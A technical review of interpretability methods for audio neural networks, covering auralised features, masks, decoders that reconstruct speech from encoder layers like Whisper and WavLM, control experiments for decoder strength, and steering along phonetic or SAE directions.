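Nie's objection matters least in the first layer, where the sound comes from one filter and there is nothing to average. It also can't fully explain the third-layer results, because the same music gave a kick drum for one feature and something else for another. But a fifth-layer feature combines many first-layer filters, so a rich "texture" may be mostly the original song. Choi and colleagues compared deconvolved spectrograms using 224 synthetic signals that varied in key, chord and instrument. They kept the feature fixed and changed the sound, which shows, for example, how sensitive each layer is to a change of instrument. A test of Nie's objection would keep the sound fixed and check whether different features give different spectrograms.

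Other tools convert filter outputs to sound more directly. Islam, Debnath and colleagues (2018), in *A Gray Box Interpretable Visual Debugging Approach for Deep Sequence Learning Model*, built a web page for a three-layer network that recognizes spoken digits. The page treats each filter's output as a spectrogram and applies an inverse Fourier transform, so a user can click on a filter to hear it. Islam and colleagues did not test what people could recognize in these sounds. Yadav used networks that take waveforms as input and mapped their feature maps back to a waveform, so no borrowed phase was needed.

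### Masks

A mask is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each cell of a spectrogram. Multiplying the recording's magnitudes by the mask keeps some cells and turns down the others. Unlike deconvolution, a mask can't add energy to a cell where the recording had none. A program can compute the weights directly from a trained network, as with the relevance scores that *AudioMNIST* (2018) turns into audible explanations, or train a second network to produce the mask.

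Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, took the second route with a classifier of everyday sounds. They first broke their training spectrograms down into 100 recurring patterns of frequencies, using a technique called non-negative matrix factorization. It approximates a spectrogram as

X ≈ WH

where each column of W is a pattern, the matching row of H gives its loudness over time, and no entry is negative. They then trained a network to read the classifier's last three blocks of layers and output H. Its training rewards an H that rebuilds the spectrogram and from which a small extra layer can reproduce the classifier's answer. The weights of that extra layer show how much each pattern contributed to the predicted class.

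To produce the sound, the researchers keep the patterns whose contribution passes a threshold. If the kept patterns account for 3 of the 4 units of energy that WH predicts in a cell, the mask value for that cell is 0.75. The phase comes from the original recording, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. They tested the chosen patterns by removing them from the recording and running the classifier again. With the lowest threshold, which removes the most, the probability of the predicted class fell by a median of 0.11. Removing the same number of random patterns had almost no effect. So the chosen patterns matter, but removing them usually didn't change the decision much.

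Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan dropped the fixed patterns. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024), a decoder network reads the classifier's four deepest sets of activations and outputs the mask M directly. Training minimizes

λ₁ · L(M ⊙ X) − λ₂ · L((1 − M) ⊙ X) + R(M)

Here X is the magnitude spectrogram and ⊙ multiplies cell by cell. L is the negative log of the probability the classifier assigns to its original answer, so L is small when that answer is still likely. The first term favours masks that keep enough sound for the classifier to repeat its answer, and the second favours masks that discard nothing useful for that answer. R penalizes large masks, because keeping everything would otherwise easily satisfy the first term. The decoder masks the full spectrogram, not the mel version that the classifier takes as input, so the program can attach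 the original phase and invert the result without a vocoder.

Their main measure of faithfulness is

FF = f(X) − f((1 − M) ⊙ X)

where f is the classifier's score for its original answer. A high value means that the score collapses when the masked part is gone. On mixtures of two everyday sounds, FF was 0.39, against 0.20 for *Listen to Interpret*. In another test, on recordings with added white noise, masks that covered 6% of the spectrogram gave 0.33. Removing the entire spectrogram gave 0.34, so nearly everything the classifier relied on was in that 6%.

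The results were less consistent when Paissan and colleagues ran the classifier on only the part of each recording that the mask kept. Its answer matched the original for 81% of the two-sound mixtures but only 42% of single sounds with background noise. For those noisy single sounds, most of the clips a listener would hear as the reason for the classifier's answer led it to a different one.

Fifteen listeners, who knew the predicted class, rated from 0 to 100 how well each sound matched the part of the recording with that class. The instructions told them to consider audio quality too. On five random mixtures, the new method averaged 64.0 and *Listen to Interpret* averaged 50.8. On four examples from the *Listen to Interpret* website, the averages were closer, at 59.1 for the new method and 55.1 for the older one.

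The researchers raised the ratings further by adding a term to R that pulls the masked spectrogram towards the original. At one setting, the average rating on the random mixtures rose from 64.0 to 66.7, while FF on similar mixtures fell from 0.39 to 0.34. The share of mixtures for which the kept part made the classifier more confident than the full recording fell from 61% to 38%. Listeners slightly preferred sounds that contained more of the recording and were less faithful to the classifier.

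### From decisions to hidden features

Both of these methods explain why a classifier chose a class. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extends the second one to models that match sounds with text descriptions, but it still explains an output. Nothing in the mathematics requires that. If a(X) is the activation of one hidden unit at a chosen frame, we could look for the mask that maximizes

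a(M ⊙ X) − λ · a((1 − M) ⊙ X) − μ‖M‖₁

where the last term again penalizes large masks. For a feature like "the last sound was nasal", a good mask would keep the "n" that comes before the peak.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have filtered recordings down to the part that a hidden unit of Whisper, HuBERT or WavLM uses. Work on speech recognizers has explained only their output. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) groups the cells of a log-mel spectrogram by energy, disturbs each group and measures the effect on one predicted piece of text, such as "us". It then keeps the 3% of cells that matter most. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) learns its masks from a classifier's prediction. The closest work on hidden features is by Aparin and colleagues, who average spectrograms but don't remove parts of them to see whether the activation survives.

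### What the recording contributes

A masked recording can sound natural for reasons unrelated to the feature. Suppose a Whisper unit responds to the hiss of "s", and its mask keeps the high frequencies at full strength and reduces everything else to a tenth of its magnitude. The reduced sound is 20 decibels quieter but still easy to hear in a quiet room. The listener hears a hiss with a real voice faintly speaking a sentence behind it, and may conclude that the unit tracks a word.

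The phase also carries information about the recording. It fixes when a drum hit or a pulse of the vocal cords falls within each window, so the rebuilt sound has the right timing even if the magnitudes are poor. One could measure this by attaching the same phase to an unrelated set of magnitudes. Any words still audible would have come from the phase. The borrowed phase can also degrade the sound, because it no longer fits the new magnitudes. Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024), in *LMAC-TD*, attribute artifacts in the earlier method to it, and they replaced the masked spectrogram with a network designed to separate mixed voices, which outputs a waveform directly. Nineteen listeners preferred the new sounds.

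But a separation network is good at isolating sounds regardless of what the classifier does. Mancini and colleagues varied how much their system relied on the classifier's hidden activations. When they turned that input off entirely, FF on single sounds with background noise stayed at 0.42, and the classifier's answer to the kept sound matched its original answer in 86% of cases, down from 91%. The separator had learned during training which sounds the classifier needs, so it could mostly isolate them from the recording alone. A clean dog bark from such a system therefore shows that the classifier can use barks, but reveals less about which of its activations represent them.

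### Running the filtered sound through the encoder

Feeding the filtered audio back to the encoder and measuring the activation resolves much of this. Say a unit reaches 5.0 on the original clip. If the filtered sound gives 4.6 and the audio the filter removed gives 0.4, the filter has kept the part of the clip that activates the unit. If both give about 4.6, the clip contains two parts that can each activate the unit, and the filter kept one of them. If the filtered sound gives 0.4, whatever the listener recognized in it is not enough to activate the unit. A random mask that keeps the same amount of energy gives a baseline. Choi and colleagues don't report such a test for their auralised music.

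The measurement should use the finished waveform. Paissan and colleagues trained their decoder by converting the masked spectrogram directly into the classifier's input, without producing audio. Masked magnitudes combined with the original phases are rarely the exact spectrogram of any waveform, so the finished waveform's spectrogram differs slightly from the one the classifier scored. Mancini and colleagues avoided this by feeding the waveform to the classifier during training.

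The test should also use the same model. *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026) tested whether the part of a clip that is enough for one classifier is enough for another, and found that this depends on the task. *Listening with Attention* (2026) applies a gradual version of the test to speech recognition, restoring the highest-ranked frames a few at a time and measuring how fast the transcript recovers. It treats the resulting curves as supporting evidence, not proof, that those frames are sufficient.

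A low activation on the remainder can mislead, because the values that replace the removed part of a spectrogram can also affect the model's output. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, masked 1,100 clips completely and ran three sound classifiers on the results. When every cell was set to zero, the top label was "silence" for two classifiers and "music" for the third. When each cell was set to the average level for its frequency instead, one classifier labeled 857 of the clips "mains hum".

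They also partly masked the clips and tracked all 527 class scores. Between 41% and 77% of the change in the scores, depending on the classifier and the filler, was off the straight line between the fully masked clip and the original. Some of that is expected, since half a clip may contain different sounds from the whole. But for several combinations of classifier and filler, the main direction away from the line stayed nearly the same however much they masked, which suggests that the filler was partly responsible.

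Speech encoders are probably vulnerable to this as well. Aparin and colleagues found onset and ending features in several layers of both Whisper and HuBERT. Masking out part of a spectrogram creates a sudden end and a sudden beginning, so these features could respond to the edges of the mask. Repeating the measurement with zeros, average levels and noise as the filler would expose many such cases, since an activation that depends on the filler can't be due to the kept sound alone.

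A mask trained to pass the test may do so with a speckled pattern that excites the unit but resembles nothing a person would pick out. This can happen because the mask has so many free values, 20,100 for one second of Whisper's spectrogram before pooling into mel bands. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* penalizes differences between neighbouring cells, which forces the mask into larger patches. The result is easier to listen to, but the penalty could also blur a feature that depends on fine detail, such as the spacing of a voice's harmonics.

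## Speech reconstructed from a whole layer

A mask can only turn down parts of a recording, so whatever a listener hears still comes from the original. Researchers can instead generate the sound from the encoder's activations alone. They freeze the encoder's weights and train a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations. Then they listen to what the reconstruction preserves. If the words are clear but every speaker has the same voice, the layer may have kept the words and dropped the voices. These experiments are hard to interpret because the decoder could also have lost the voices.

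### What survives in a speech recognizer

Li, Yuan and Lee (2019), in *What Does a Network Layer Hear?*, tried this on networks that transcribe speech. If h_k stands for the activations of layer k on a recording x, they trained a separate decoder D_k for each layer to minimize

L = ‖x̃ − x‖, where x̃ = D_k(h_k)

Here x and x̃ are mel spectrograms with 80 bands, and the loss adds up the absolute differences between them.

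This loss determines what a missing detail sounds like. Suppose a layer has the same activations for three recordings whose energy in one band is 2, 3 and 7. The decoder has to output a single value for all three, and 3 gives the smallest total error, 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. When a layer doesn't distinguish between voices, the decoder settles on a middle value like this in every band, so the listener hears a muffled voice somewhere between them.

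The decoder takes one frame at a time as input. A decoder given the whole sentence might infer a missing vowel from the neighbouring sounds, and a listener would wrongly conclude that the layer had kept the vowel. Each vector still contains some context, because the recognizer's recurrent layers carry information from other frames in both directions along the recording. If each frame contains only a faint trace of the speaker's voice, a one-frame decoder may not recover the voice, though one that averaged over hundreds of frames might. To get audio, Li and colleagues approximately undid the pooling into mel bands and ran Griffin-Lim, which avoided using a trained vocoder that could add speech sounds missing from the decoder's output.

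They used two recognizer designs, one with four convolutional layers followed by five recurrent layers and the other with only the recurrent layers. They trained each on 100 hours of audiobooks, once with clean speech and once with added noise. These recognizers got 22% to 31% of words wrong, so they are much weaker than Whisper.

To measure how much of the voice was left, they gave pairs of reconstructions to a speaker verification system, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person. Its equal error rate is the error at the setting where it wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same speaker, and guessing gives 50%. The rate was 3.3% on the original recordings, 4.4% on clean speech reconstructed from the first convolutional layer, and 7.2% after all four convolutional layers. It then rose to 16.5% at the first recurrent layer, 30.0% at the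 third and 48.1% at the fifth and last, where the system could hardly tell one speaker from another.

Reconstructions from deep layers are also more distorted, and distortion alone can make it hard for a system trained on ordinary recordings to tell voices apart. Li and colleagues therefore tested human listeners, who heard reconstructions from two speakers and then chose which of the two a third reconstruction matched. They used ten of these triplets for each of six layers. Most people chose correctly for the layers before the first recurrent one, and errors rose sharply after it. This agrees with the automatic measure, but ten triplets per layer are too few to show exactly where the voice disappears, since a person who guesses gets at least seven right 17% of the time.

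Background noise disappeared as well. In one example with piano music behind the speech, the piano was still audible in the reconstruction from the first recurrent layer of the recognizer trained on clean speech, but it was mostly gone by that layer in the recognizer trained on noisy speech. The decoders had the same design, so the difference probably comes from the recognizers. Li, Yuan and Lee also put reconstructions online, where visitors can pair any of eight sentences with any of four kinds of noise and hear the reconstruction from each layer.

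### Two checks on other networks

Researchers can also reconstruct speech without training a decoder. In *On Using Backpropagation for Speech Texture Generation and Voice Conversion*, Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2017) adjusted a waveform by gradient steps until it produced the same activations as a real recording at one layer of a speech recognizer. Reconstructions from the first layer were nearly exact. Listeners could still tell a speaker's gender in reconstructions from the last of ten convolutional layers, but in those from the two fully connected layers that followed, the words were barely intelligible and the speaker's identity was lost. Sounds made this way, known as model metamers, have since been used in listening tests.

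This agrees with the later result of Li and colleagues, and here a weak decoder could not be the cause. But a search can fail for other reasons. For the two deepest layers, Chorowski and colleagues had to add a term that matched the loudness of each frame before silence came out correctly. They suspected that the network had learned to ignore loudness, since it gave the same output for silence and for white noise at various volumes.

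The second check covers encoders closer to those in use now. In *InsideSSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) trained a decoder on each layer of the 12-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. Their decoder is much stronger than a one-frame network. It generates a mel spectrogram from random noise in small steps, guided by the activations, and a HiFi-GAN vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound. They also ran each decoder on the activations of the other layers. This preserved spoken content well, with a similarity score above 0.80 between any two of layers 1 to 10 in wav2vec 2.0. It preserved voices less well between distant layers.

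Decoders trained on deep layers also worked on earlier ones, but decoders trained on early layers worked much less well on deeper ones. A decoder trained on an early layer presumably relies on fine acoustic detail, which is missing or rearranged in later layers. Linear probes, simple models that predict a property directly from the activations, support this explanation without depending on a decoder. In WavLM and HuBERT, probes predicted phonemes best from layers 7 and 8. They predicted pitch and speaker best from the early layers and got worse with depth, though some pitch information remained in every layer.

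### What hinders reconstruction from Whisper

In *Speaking Clearly*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to build a speech codec on Whisper's encoder and first had to find out why its output made poor audio. They trained HiFi-GAN on recordings of a single speaker to generate speech from the frozen encoder's final layer. They scored the results with PESQ, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate speech quality, on which an unaltered recording gets about 4.5. Speech generated from the ordinary encoder scored 1.24, near the bottom of the scale.

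They then removed the GELU functions after the two convolutional layers at the input and the positional encodings, without retraining the encoder. GELU pushes strongly negative numbers close to zero, so some detail in the spectrogram may become very hard to recover. The positional encodings are fixed vectors that Whisper adds to each frame to mark its place in the 30-second input. PESQ rose to 2.95 with only the positional encodings removed, 3.60 with only the GELUs removed, and 3.67 with both removed. STOI, an automatic measure of intelligibility, rose from 0.82 to 0.97.

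Adding a known vector to a frame can't destroy information, because subtracting it restores the frame. So the gain from removing the positional encodings must have another cause. Later layers may process the frames differently, or frames may be easier for the vocoder to convert to audio without the position mixed in. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that later layers are involved. In a recording of someone counting from one to four and back, attention in a middle layer stayed closer to the current frame with the encodings and spread across the repeated words without them.

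A larger test used a full codec, trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, that stores speech at 1.1 kilobits per second. A separate recognizer transcribed the decoded speech and got 5.95% of words wrong with the ordinary encoder. Removing the positional encodings reduced this to 5.42%, removing the GELUs to 3.74%, and removing both to 2.75%, against 2.16% for the original recordings. The codec's decoder mirrored the encoder, so each change altered both networks. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a better decoder.

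The clearest audio in these experiments comes from a simplified version of Whisper. All its later layers received inputs that they never saw in training, which changed their activations. The pitch measurements are more useful for judging what the ordinary encoder retains. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear models to predict pitch from each layer on recordings of Mandarin. In ordinary Whisper, the correlation with the true pitch was 0.78 until about the sixth of 12 layers and then fell to 0.58. In the simplified version, it stayed at about 0.76. A feature in the deep layers of ordinary Whisper is therefore less likely to track exact pitch, whatever a reconstruction of the layer sounds like.

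### One decoder for four encoders

Comparing encoders by ear is unfair if each one has a different decoder. Glytsos and McFee (2026), in *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, gave four encoders the same decoder design and training. They started from Stable Audio Open, a diffusion model that generates sound from text descriptions, replaced the text input with an encoder's output, and trained a separate copy for each encoder. The four were VGGish and ConvNeXt, which are sound classifiers, CLAP, which learned to match audio with text, and EnCodec, a codec that learned to rebuild its input.

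Glytsos and McFee tested on five-second clips of music. They removed the vocals because Stable Audio Open was trained on instrumental music and sound effects, so the results are not direct evidence about speech. They trained on about 220,000 tracks and tested on 26,367 others by different artists. After reconstructing a test clip, they ranked all 26,367 original clips by similarity to the reconstruction and checked whether the right one came first. They also ran a music tagger on each original and its reconstruction and counted how many of the top ten tags the two shared.

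| Encoder output | Numbers per clip | Right clip ranked first | Tags in common, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | about 800 | 0.4% | 7.3 |
| CLAP, one vector for the clip | 512 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| CLAP, one vector per second | 2,560 | 2.4% | 7.7 |
| ConvNeXt, averaged over frequency | about 13,000 | 9.4% | 8.0 |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies kept separate | about 90,000 | 35.2% | 8.1 |
| EnCodec | 96,000 | 89.4% | 8.5 |
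| EnCodec with its own decoder | 96,000 | 100% | 9.1 |

A random guess would put the right clip first 0.004% of the time. Even VGGish did about 100 times better than that, but its reconstructions still almost never identified the recording. The tag scores vary much less, from 7.3 to 8.5 with the shared decoder. Glytsos and McFee found that reconstructions from VGGish and CLAP could miss the exact pitch or timing while keeping a similar texture and mix of instruments.

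It's hard to judge how good 7.3 tags out of ten is, because Glytsos and McFee don't report the overlap between unrelated clips. Many songs in a large collection will share tags such as "rock" or "guitar". The retrieval test is easier to interpret because it has a built-in baseline.

The two rows for ConvNeXt are more informative than a comparison between different encoders because they share the same network and type of decoder. The rise from 9.4% to 35.2% when frequencies are kept separate therefore shows how much averaging over them removes. Output size alone doesn't determine the score, since ConvNeXt with separate frequencies supplies nearly as many numbers as EnCodec but scores far lower. That may be because training a classifier doesn't reward keeping details that don't help it classify, although the two networks also differ in design and training data.

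EnCodec's output contains enough information for its own decoder to produce an almost perfect copy of the music, but with the shared decoder the right clip ranked first only 89.4% of the time. The shared decoder's reconstructions had an average similarity to the originals of 0.47, against 0.89 for the native decoder's. So the shared decoder loses something even when the information is there, and it may lose more with encoders whose output is harder to decode. Glytsos and McFee warn that a failed reconstruction may reflect the limits of the decoder.

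### Weak decoders and strong ones

The master's thesis *Can you hear what I've learned?* (Tomatis, 2025) gives a clear example of poor reconstructions caused by the network trained to decode the activations. Tomatis trained small networks to translate the activations of AST, a classifier of everyday sounds, into the internal vectors of an audio codec, whose own decoder turned them into sound. On a recording with sharp peaks and a silent stretch, one network design preserved both. Another, given the same activations, produced almost pure noise. A third produced noise at one learning rate (the size of the training steps) and understandable sound at a lower one. Someone who had tried only the bad settings might have concluded that AST discards nearly everything.

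Strong decoders cause the opposite mistake. In *From Hallucination to Articulation*, Yi and Kim (2026) compressed HuBERT's activations to a few bits per frame and trained a HiFi-GAN vocoder to rebuild the speech. Sometimes the compressed code no longer specified a phoneme, and the vocoder produced a clean but wrong one instead of a noisy or unclear sound. Yi and Kim call this a phoneme hallucination. A listener without the original would not notice that information was missing.

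The speech recognizer used to score the result can also hide such errors. On speech from the codec without the corrections, wav2vec 2.0 got 8.8% of words wrong, up from 1.7% on the original recordings. Whisper large-v3 got only 3.0% wrong, up from 0.95%, probably because it uses the rest of the sentence to correct some of the wrong phonemes.

The decoder can also receive information from another source. In *Speech Resynthesis from Discrete Disentangled Self-Supervised Representations*, Polyak, Adi and colleagues (2021) gave their decoder pitch and speaker identity separately from the speech content. This is a sensible way to build a controllable synthesizer, but the right voice in its output doesn't show that the content vectors contained information about the voice. The single speaker in Zhang and colleagues' first test creates a similar problem, since a vocoder trained on only one voice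 can produce that voice from any input.

People who reconstruct images from brain scans have run into the same problem. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) explains that even if truthful reconstructions look realistic, a realistic one isn't necessarily likely to be truthful. Suppose 20 of 100 reconstructions are truthful, and all 20 look realistic. If the decoder is weak and only 5 of the other 80 look realistic, then 20 of the 25 realistic ones (80%) are truthful. If the decoder is strong and 76 of the other 80 look realistic, only 20 of 96 (about 21%) are truthful. The brain data, or the encoder, could be exactly the same in both cases.

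When a small one-frame decoder recovers a speaker's voice, the layer almost certainly contains that information, because the decoder has little ability to invent it. When a strong decoder fails after careful training, that is better evidence that the information is missing than a small decoder's failure would be. With any decoder, natural-sounding output is weak evidence of what the layer contains, because a decoder can learn what speech usually sounds like. Details specific to the recording, such as which sentence was said or where the pitch rose, are much stronger evidence because the decoder has to get them from the layer.

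### Controls

To check whether a decoder is too weak, one can train it on activations known to contain the detail. On Li and colleagues' first layer, the error rate is only about one point higher than on the original recordings, so their decoder and Griffin-Lim can reproduce voices. EnCodec provides the same check for Glytsos and McFee. But a decoder that passes may still fail on a deep layer that contains the voice, because the voice may be in a more tangled form than a four-layer network can undo. A larger decoder, or a probe trained on the same layer, would help to show whether the voice is there.

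One way to test whether a decoder is strong is to give it no information and see what it produces. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained brain-decoding systems on random numbers in place of brain recordings. A system that produces text still scored about 0.79 on BERT score, a measure of similarity in meaning on which 1 is a perfect match. That score would look impressive without this comparison. The paper also compressed real recordings through a narrow bottleneck before decoding. One image system kept 75% to 100% of its original performance, depending on the measure, when about 14,000 measurements were reduced to 50 numbers. Most of the picture quality came from the generative model, not from the extra brain data.

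The baseline has to use the same procedure as the main experiment. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of mental image reconstruction, notes that researchers have obtained convincing pictures even from randomized brain data by sampling many times and keeping the best. Choosing the best of several audio samples for a demo page could have the same effect.

Researchers could also run the decoder on activations from a recording of a different person, with nothing else changed, and compare the two outputs. Qualities that stay the same, such as a warm studio tone or an American accent, probably come from the decoder, while any differences must come from the activations.

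A decoder that starts from random noise allows another test. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) generated many images from the same activation vector of an image network. They argued that the vector contained the details that stayed the same across samples but not those that varied. For speech, one could generate a sentence ten times from one layer. If the words stay the same and the voice keeps changing, the layer contains the words but not the voice. If the voice stays the same, the result is less conclusive, because the decoder may be able to produce only one voice, which the swap test would reveal.

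Bordes and colleagues also ran their samples back through the encoder. Among the activations of 50,000 validation images, the closest match to a sample was nearly always the image they had started from. So the invented details hardly changed the encoder's activations, as one would expect of details the encoder ignores. But if a reconstructed sentence gives quite different activations from the original, the decoder has lost or added something the encoder responds to.

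The choice of similarity measure can undermine these results. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), an analysis of false positives from generative models, describes images reconstructed from the features of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. When the same features were used to judge the results, the method picked the right image from a pair about 75% of the time. But the reconstructions looked very different from the originals, and a comparison of pixels was near chance. Glytsos and McFee's results have a milder version of this problem, because they ranked clips in the internal space of Stable Audio Open, where their decoder also generates its output. A decoder can't reach 35% or 89% without information about the specific clip, but these scores don't show that a person would hear the resemblance. Glytsos and McFee also measured the distance between spectrograms, which was only weakly correlated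 with similarity in the internal space.

### Why a whole layer doesn't identify a feature

Even a perfect reconstruction shows only what the layer as a whole contains. The decoder takes all the coordinates of a frame as input at once, 768 in Whisper Small, and its output doesn't show which of them produced a given sound.

The reconstructed audio would be the same for any choice of features. Rotating the residual stream changes what each coordinate means, but a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same audio, just as Whisper's later layers can compensate for the rotation. A listener therefore can't use the audio to decide whether the right features are the coordinates, the directions of a sparse autoencoder or some other set of directions.

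The decoder may assemble a clear "m" from dozens of directions that each track something else, such as voicing, nasality or the start of a syllable, so hearing an "m" in the reconstruction does not show that the layer has an "m" feature. To link a sound to one direction, a researcher has to change the activation along that direction, decode the layer again and listen for the difference.

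## Speech resynthesized after one feature is scaled

If a decoder can turn the activations of one layer of a speech encoder into sound, we can run it twice on the same recording, once with the activations unchanged and once with one feature amplified or removed, and listen for differences. If every "b" has become an "m" in the second version, the feature probably has something to do with nasal sounds. Any accent or studio tone the decoder adds will be in both versions, so a listener won't mistake it for an effect of the feature. But the decoder still determines how the change sounds.

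### Scaling, removing and adding

An SAE approximates a layer's activations x by a sum of features. If e is the part that it misses, then

x = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

To multiply the activation of feature i by α and leave the rest alone, we compute

x′ = x + (α − 1) · fᵢ · dᵢ

Suppose the feature's activation at some frame is 2. With α = 3, we add (3 − 1) · 2 = 4 units of its direction, which raises the activation to 6. With α = 0, we subtract 2 units, which removes the feature, and with α = 1 nothing changes.

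Nothing changes at frames where the activation is zero either, whatever α is. Multiplying a laughter feature by 100 has no effect on a recording without laughter. To hear what such a feature does, researchers usually add a fixed amount of the direction at every frame, or at the frames of one speech sound:

x′ = x + λd

Scaling a feature shows what it contributes to a particular recording, while adding its direction shows what that direction does to sound in general. Both edits also affect other features, because the directions in an SAE's dictionary overlap. If the row of E that computes another feature has a dot product of 0.3 with dᵢ, adding 4 units of dᵢ raises that feature's input by 1.2, which may be enough to activate it.

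The simplest way to program the edit is to change fᵢ inside the SAE, compute Df + c and pass the result on, but this drops the SAE's error e, which can be large. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of the text-to-speech model CosyVoice3, the SAE explained 82% of the variance at the edited layer. The other 18% corresponds to an e about √0.18 ≈ 0.42 times as long as a typical activation vector's distance from the average. Anyone who compares speech edited this way with the model's ordinary output therefore hears the effects of both scaling the feature and dropping e.

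The formula for x′ above avoids this because it starts from x, so both versions include e. Another solution is to compare the edited speech with an unedited SAE reconstruction, which also lacks e. That comparison is fair, but both versions may sound worse, and the feature may have a different effect without e.

Subtracting the unmodified resynthesis from the modified one gives only a rough guide to when the feature acts and at which frequencies. With a linear decoder, the difference D(x + 4d) − D(x) would isolate the feature's contribution, because it would be the same sound whatever x was. Neural decoders aren't linear, so adding 4d might add a hiss to a consonant and do nothing in a pause. The difference also depends on phase. Suppose both versions contain the same 200 Hz hum, but it starts 2.5 milliseconds later in the second. The two versions sound alike, but the delay is half a cycle,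 so their difference is a hum with twice the amplitude of either. And if the feature raises a voice from 100 to 120 Hz, the difference contains both voices. It is safer to play the versions one after the other, or to compare measurements such as pitch.

### Adding voicing to a "p"

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tried this on the last layer of WavLM with directions that they computed from labelled speech, without an SAE. They used TIMIT, a collection of recordings of 630 English speakers with the start and end of every speech sound marked. For each sound they averaged WavLM's activations over its frames. Speakers vibrate their vocal cords for voiced consonants such as "b" and "d" but not for voiceless ones such as "p" and "t", so the voicing direction is

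v = (average of the voiced consonants) − (average of the voiceless consonants)

Adding v to the frames of a "p" should give something like a "b" if voicing is much the same difference in every pair of consonants. This was tested with the arithmetic on speech sounds described earlier, in which "p" plus "d" minus "t" should land near "b". In WavLM's last layer, 92% of 236 such combinations passed, while none did with mel spectrograms. On recordings from 95 other languages, 93% passed, although WavLM had learned only from English and 68% of those combinations included a sound that English lacks.

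The voicing direction depends on how many different consonants are used to compute it. A direction computed from a single pair, such as "b" and "p", typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the full direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Choi and colleagues think this is because two sounds usually differ in several properties at once. About 256 voiced and 256 voiceless examples, drawn from assorted consonants, gave nearly the full direction.

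To make the edits audible, they trained a Vocos vocoder on 585 hours of English read aloud to recover the waveform from WavLM's last layer. In each of 3,000 test utterances, they picked one sound at random and added λv to its frames, with a random λ between −5 and 5. At λ = 1, a "p" moves by the average difference between voiceless and voiced consonants.

They repeated this for eight properties, four of vowels and four of consonants, and paired each with a measurement linked to it in phonetics. Formants are resonances of the mouth and throat, numbered from the lowest frequency up. The centre of gravity is the average frequency of a sound, weighted by the strength of each frequency. The harmonics-to-noise ratio is the strength of the regular, pitched part of a sound relative to the noisy part.

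| Property added | Measurement | Predicted change as λ rises |
|---|---|---|
| High vowel, as in "see" | First formant | Falls |
| Low vowel, as in "father" | First formant | Rises |
| Back vowel, as in "law" | Second formant | Falls |
| Rounded lips | Second formant | Falls |
| Nasal consonant, such as "m" | Width of the first formant | Falls |
| Sonorant consonant, such as "l" | Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Rises |
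| Strident consonant, such as "s" | Centre of gravity | Rises |
| Voiced consonant, such as "d" | Centre of gravity | Falls |

All eight measurements moved in the predicted direction. The nasal result is the least convincing because, according to the paper's appendix, nasal sounds have a broader first formant, which would make the width rise.

The changes were also gradual and continued well beyond λ = 1. Choi and colleagues conclude that WavLM represents these properties by degrees and not only as present or absent. Some of the smoothness may come from Vocos, since a network that responds smoothly to its input will turn a gradual change in activations into a gradual change in sound. The effect levelled off for sounds that already had the property, such as sonorant consonants, which can't become much more sonorant. Voiced and non-strident consonants behaved similarly.

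In spectrograms of an edited "b", the nasal direction weakened the burst of air at the start and added a low murmur, as in an "m". The strident direction removed the burst and added hiss above 4,000 Hz. The voicing direction made the vocal cords start vibrating earlier, and at large λ they started while the lips were still closed, as in a Spanish "b". Negative λ delayed the vibration, which brings the sound closer to a "p". Adding lip rounding to the vowel in "see" lowered its formants together, as rounding does in languages that, unlike English, have a rounded version of this vowel.

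The evidence is measurements and spectrograms, not listening tests, so we know that the frequencies moved the right way but not how often a person would hear the edited "b" as an "m". The voiced, nasal and sonorant directions also point partly the same way, as one would expect, since nasal consonants are normally voiced. A voicing edit therefore also changes nasality somewhat.

The edit also leaves the neighbouring frames unchanged, and in deep layers of WavLM those frames carry traces of the original sound. The vocoder may therefore receive a "b" in the middle and signs of a "p" on either side. Choi and colleagues point out that they used only one vocoder design, so some of the behaviour may come from the vocoder rather than WavLM.

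### Pitch, and what happens at the extremes

Directions can also come from unlabelled speech. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) averaged the activations of WavLM's sixth layer over each utterance in a collection of audiobook recordings. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. The first direction varied with pitch and gender, and the second with loudness and speaking rate.

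The researchers added multiples of each direction to every frame of 100 test utterances and resynthesized the speech with a HiFi-GAN vocoder trained on that layer. The first direction moved the average pitch between 100 and 300 Hz, more than an octave and a half, while loudness changed by only 5 decibels. The second moved loudness between 40 and 70 decibels, so the two controls are largely separate. The researchers listened to the edited speech themselves and describe its quality as good, but they did not run a listening test.

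Pitch stopped changing at about four standard deviations above or below the mean. Four other properties never changed systematically, including jitter, the small irregularities in a voice's pitch. The first direction correlated with jitter more strongly than any other, but moving along it didn't change the jitter. The direction may track pitch and gender, which happen to correlate with jitter in recordings. Alternatively, WavLM's activations may specify jitter and the vocoder may smooth it away. Editing the activations can't distinguish these explanations, but resynthesizing unedited recordings and checking whether their jitter survives would help.

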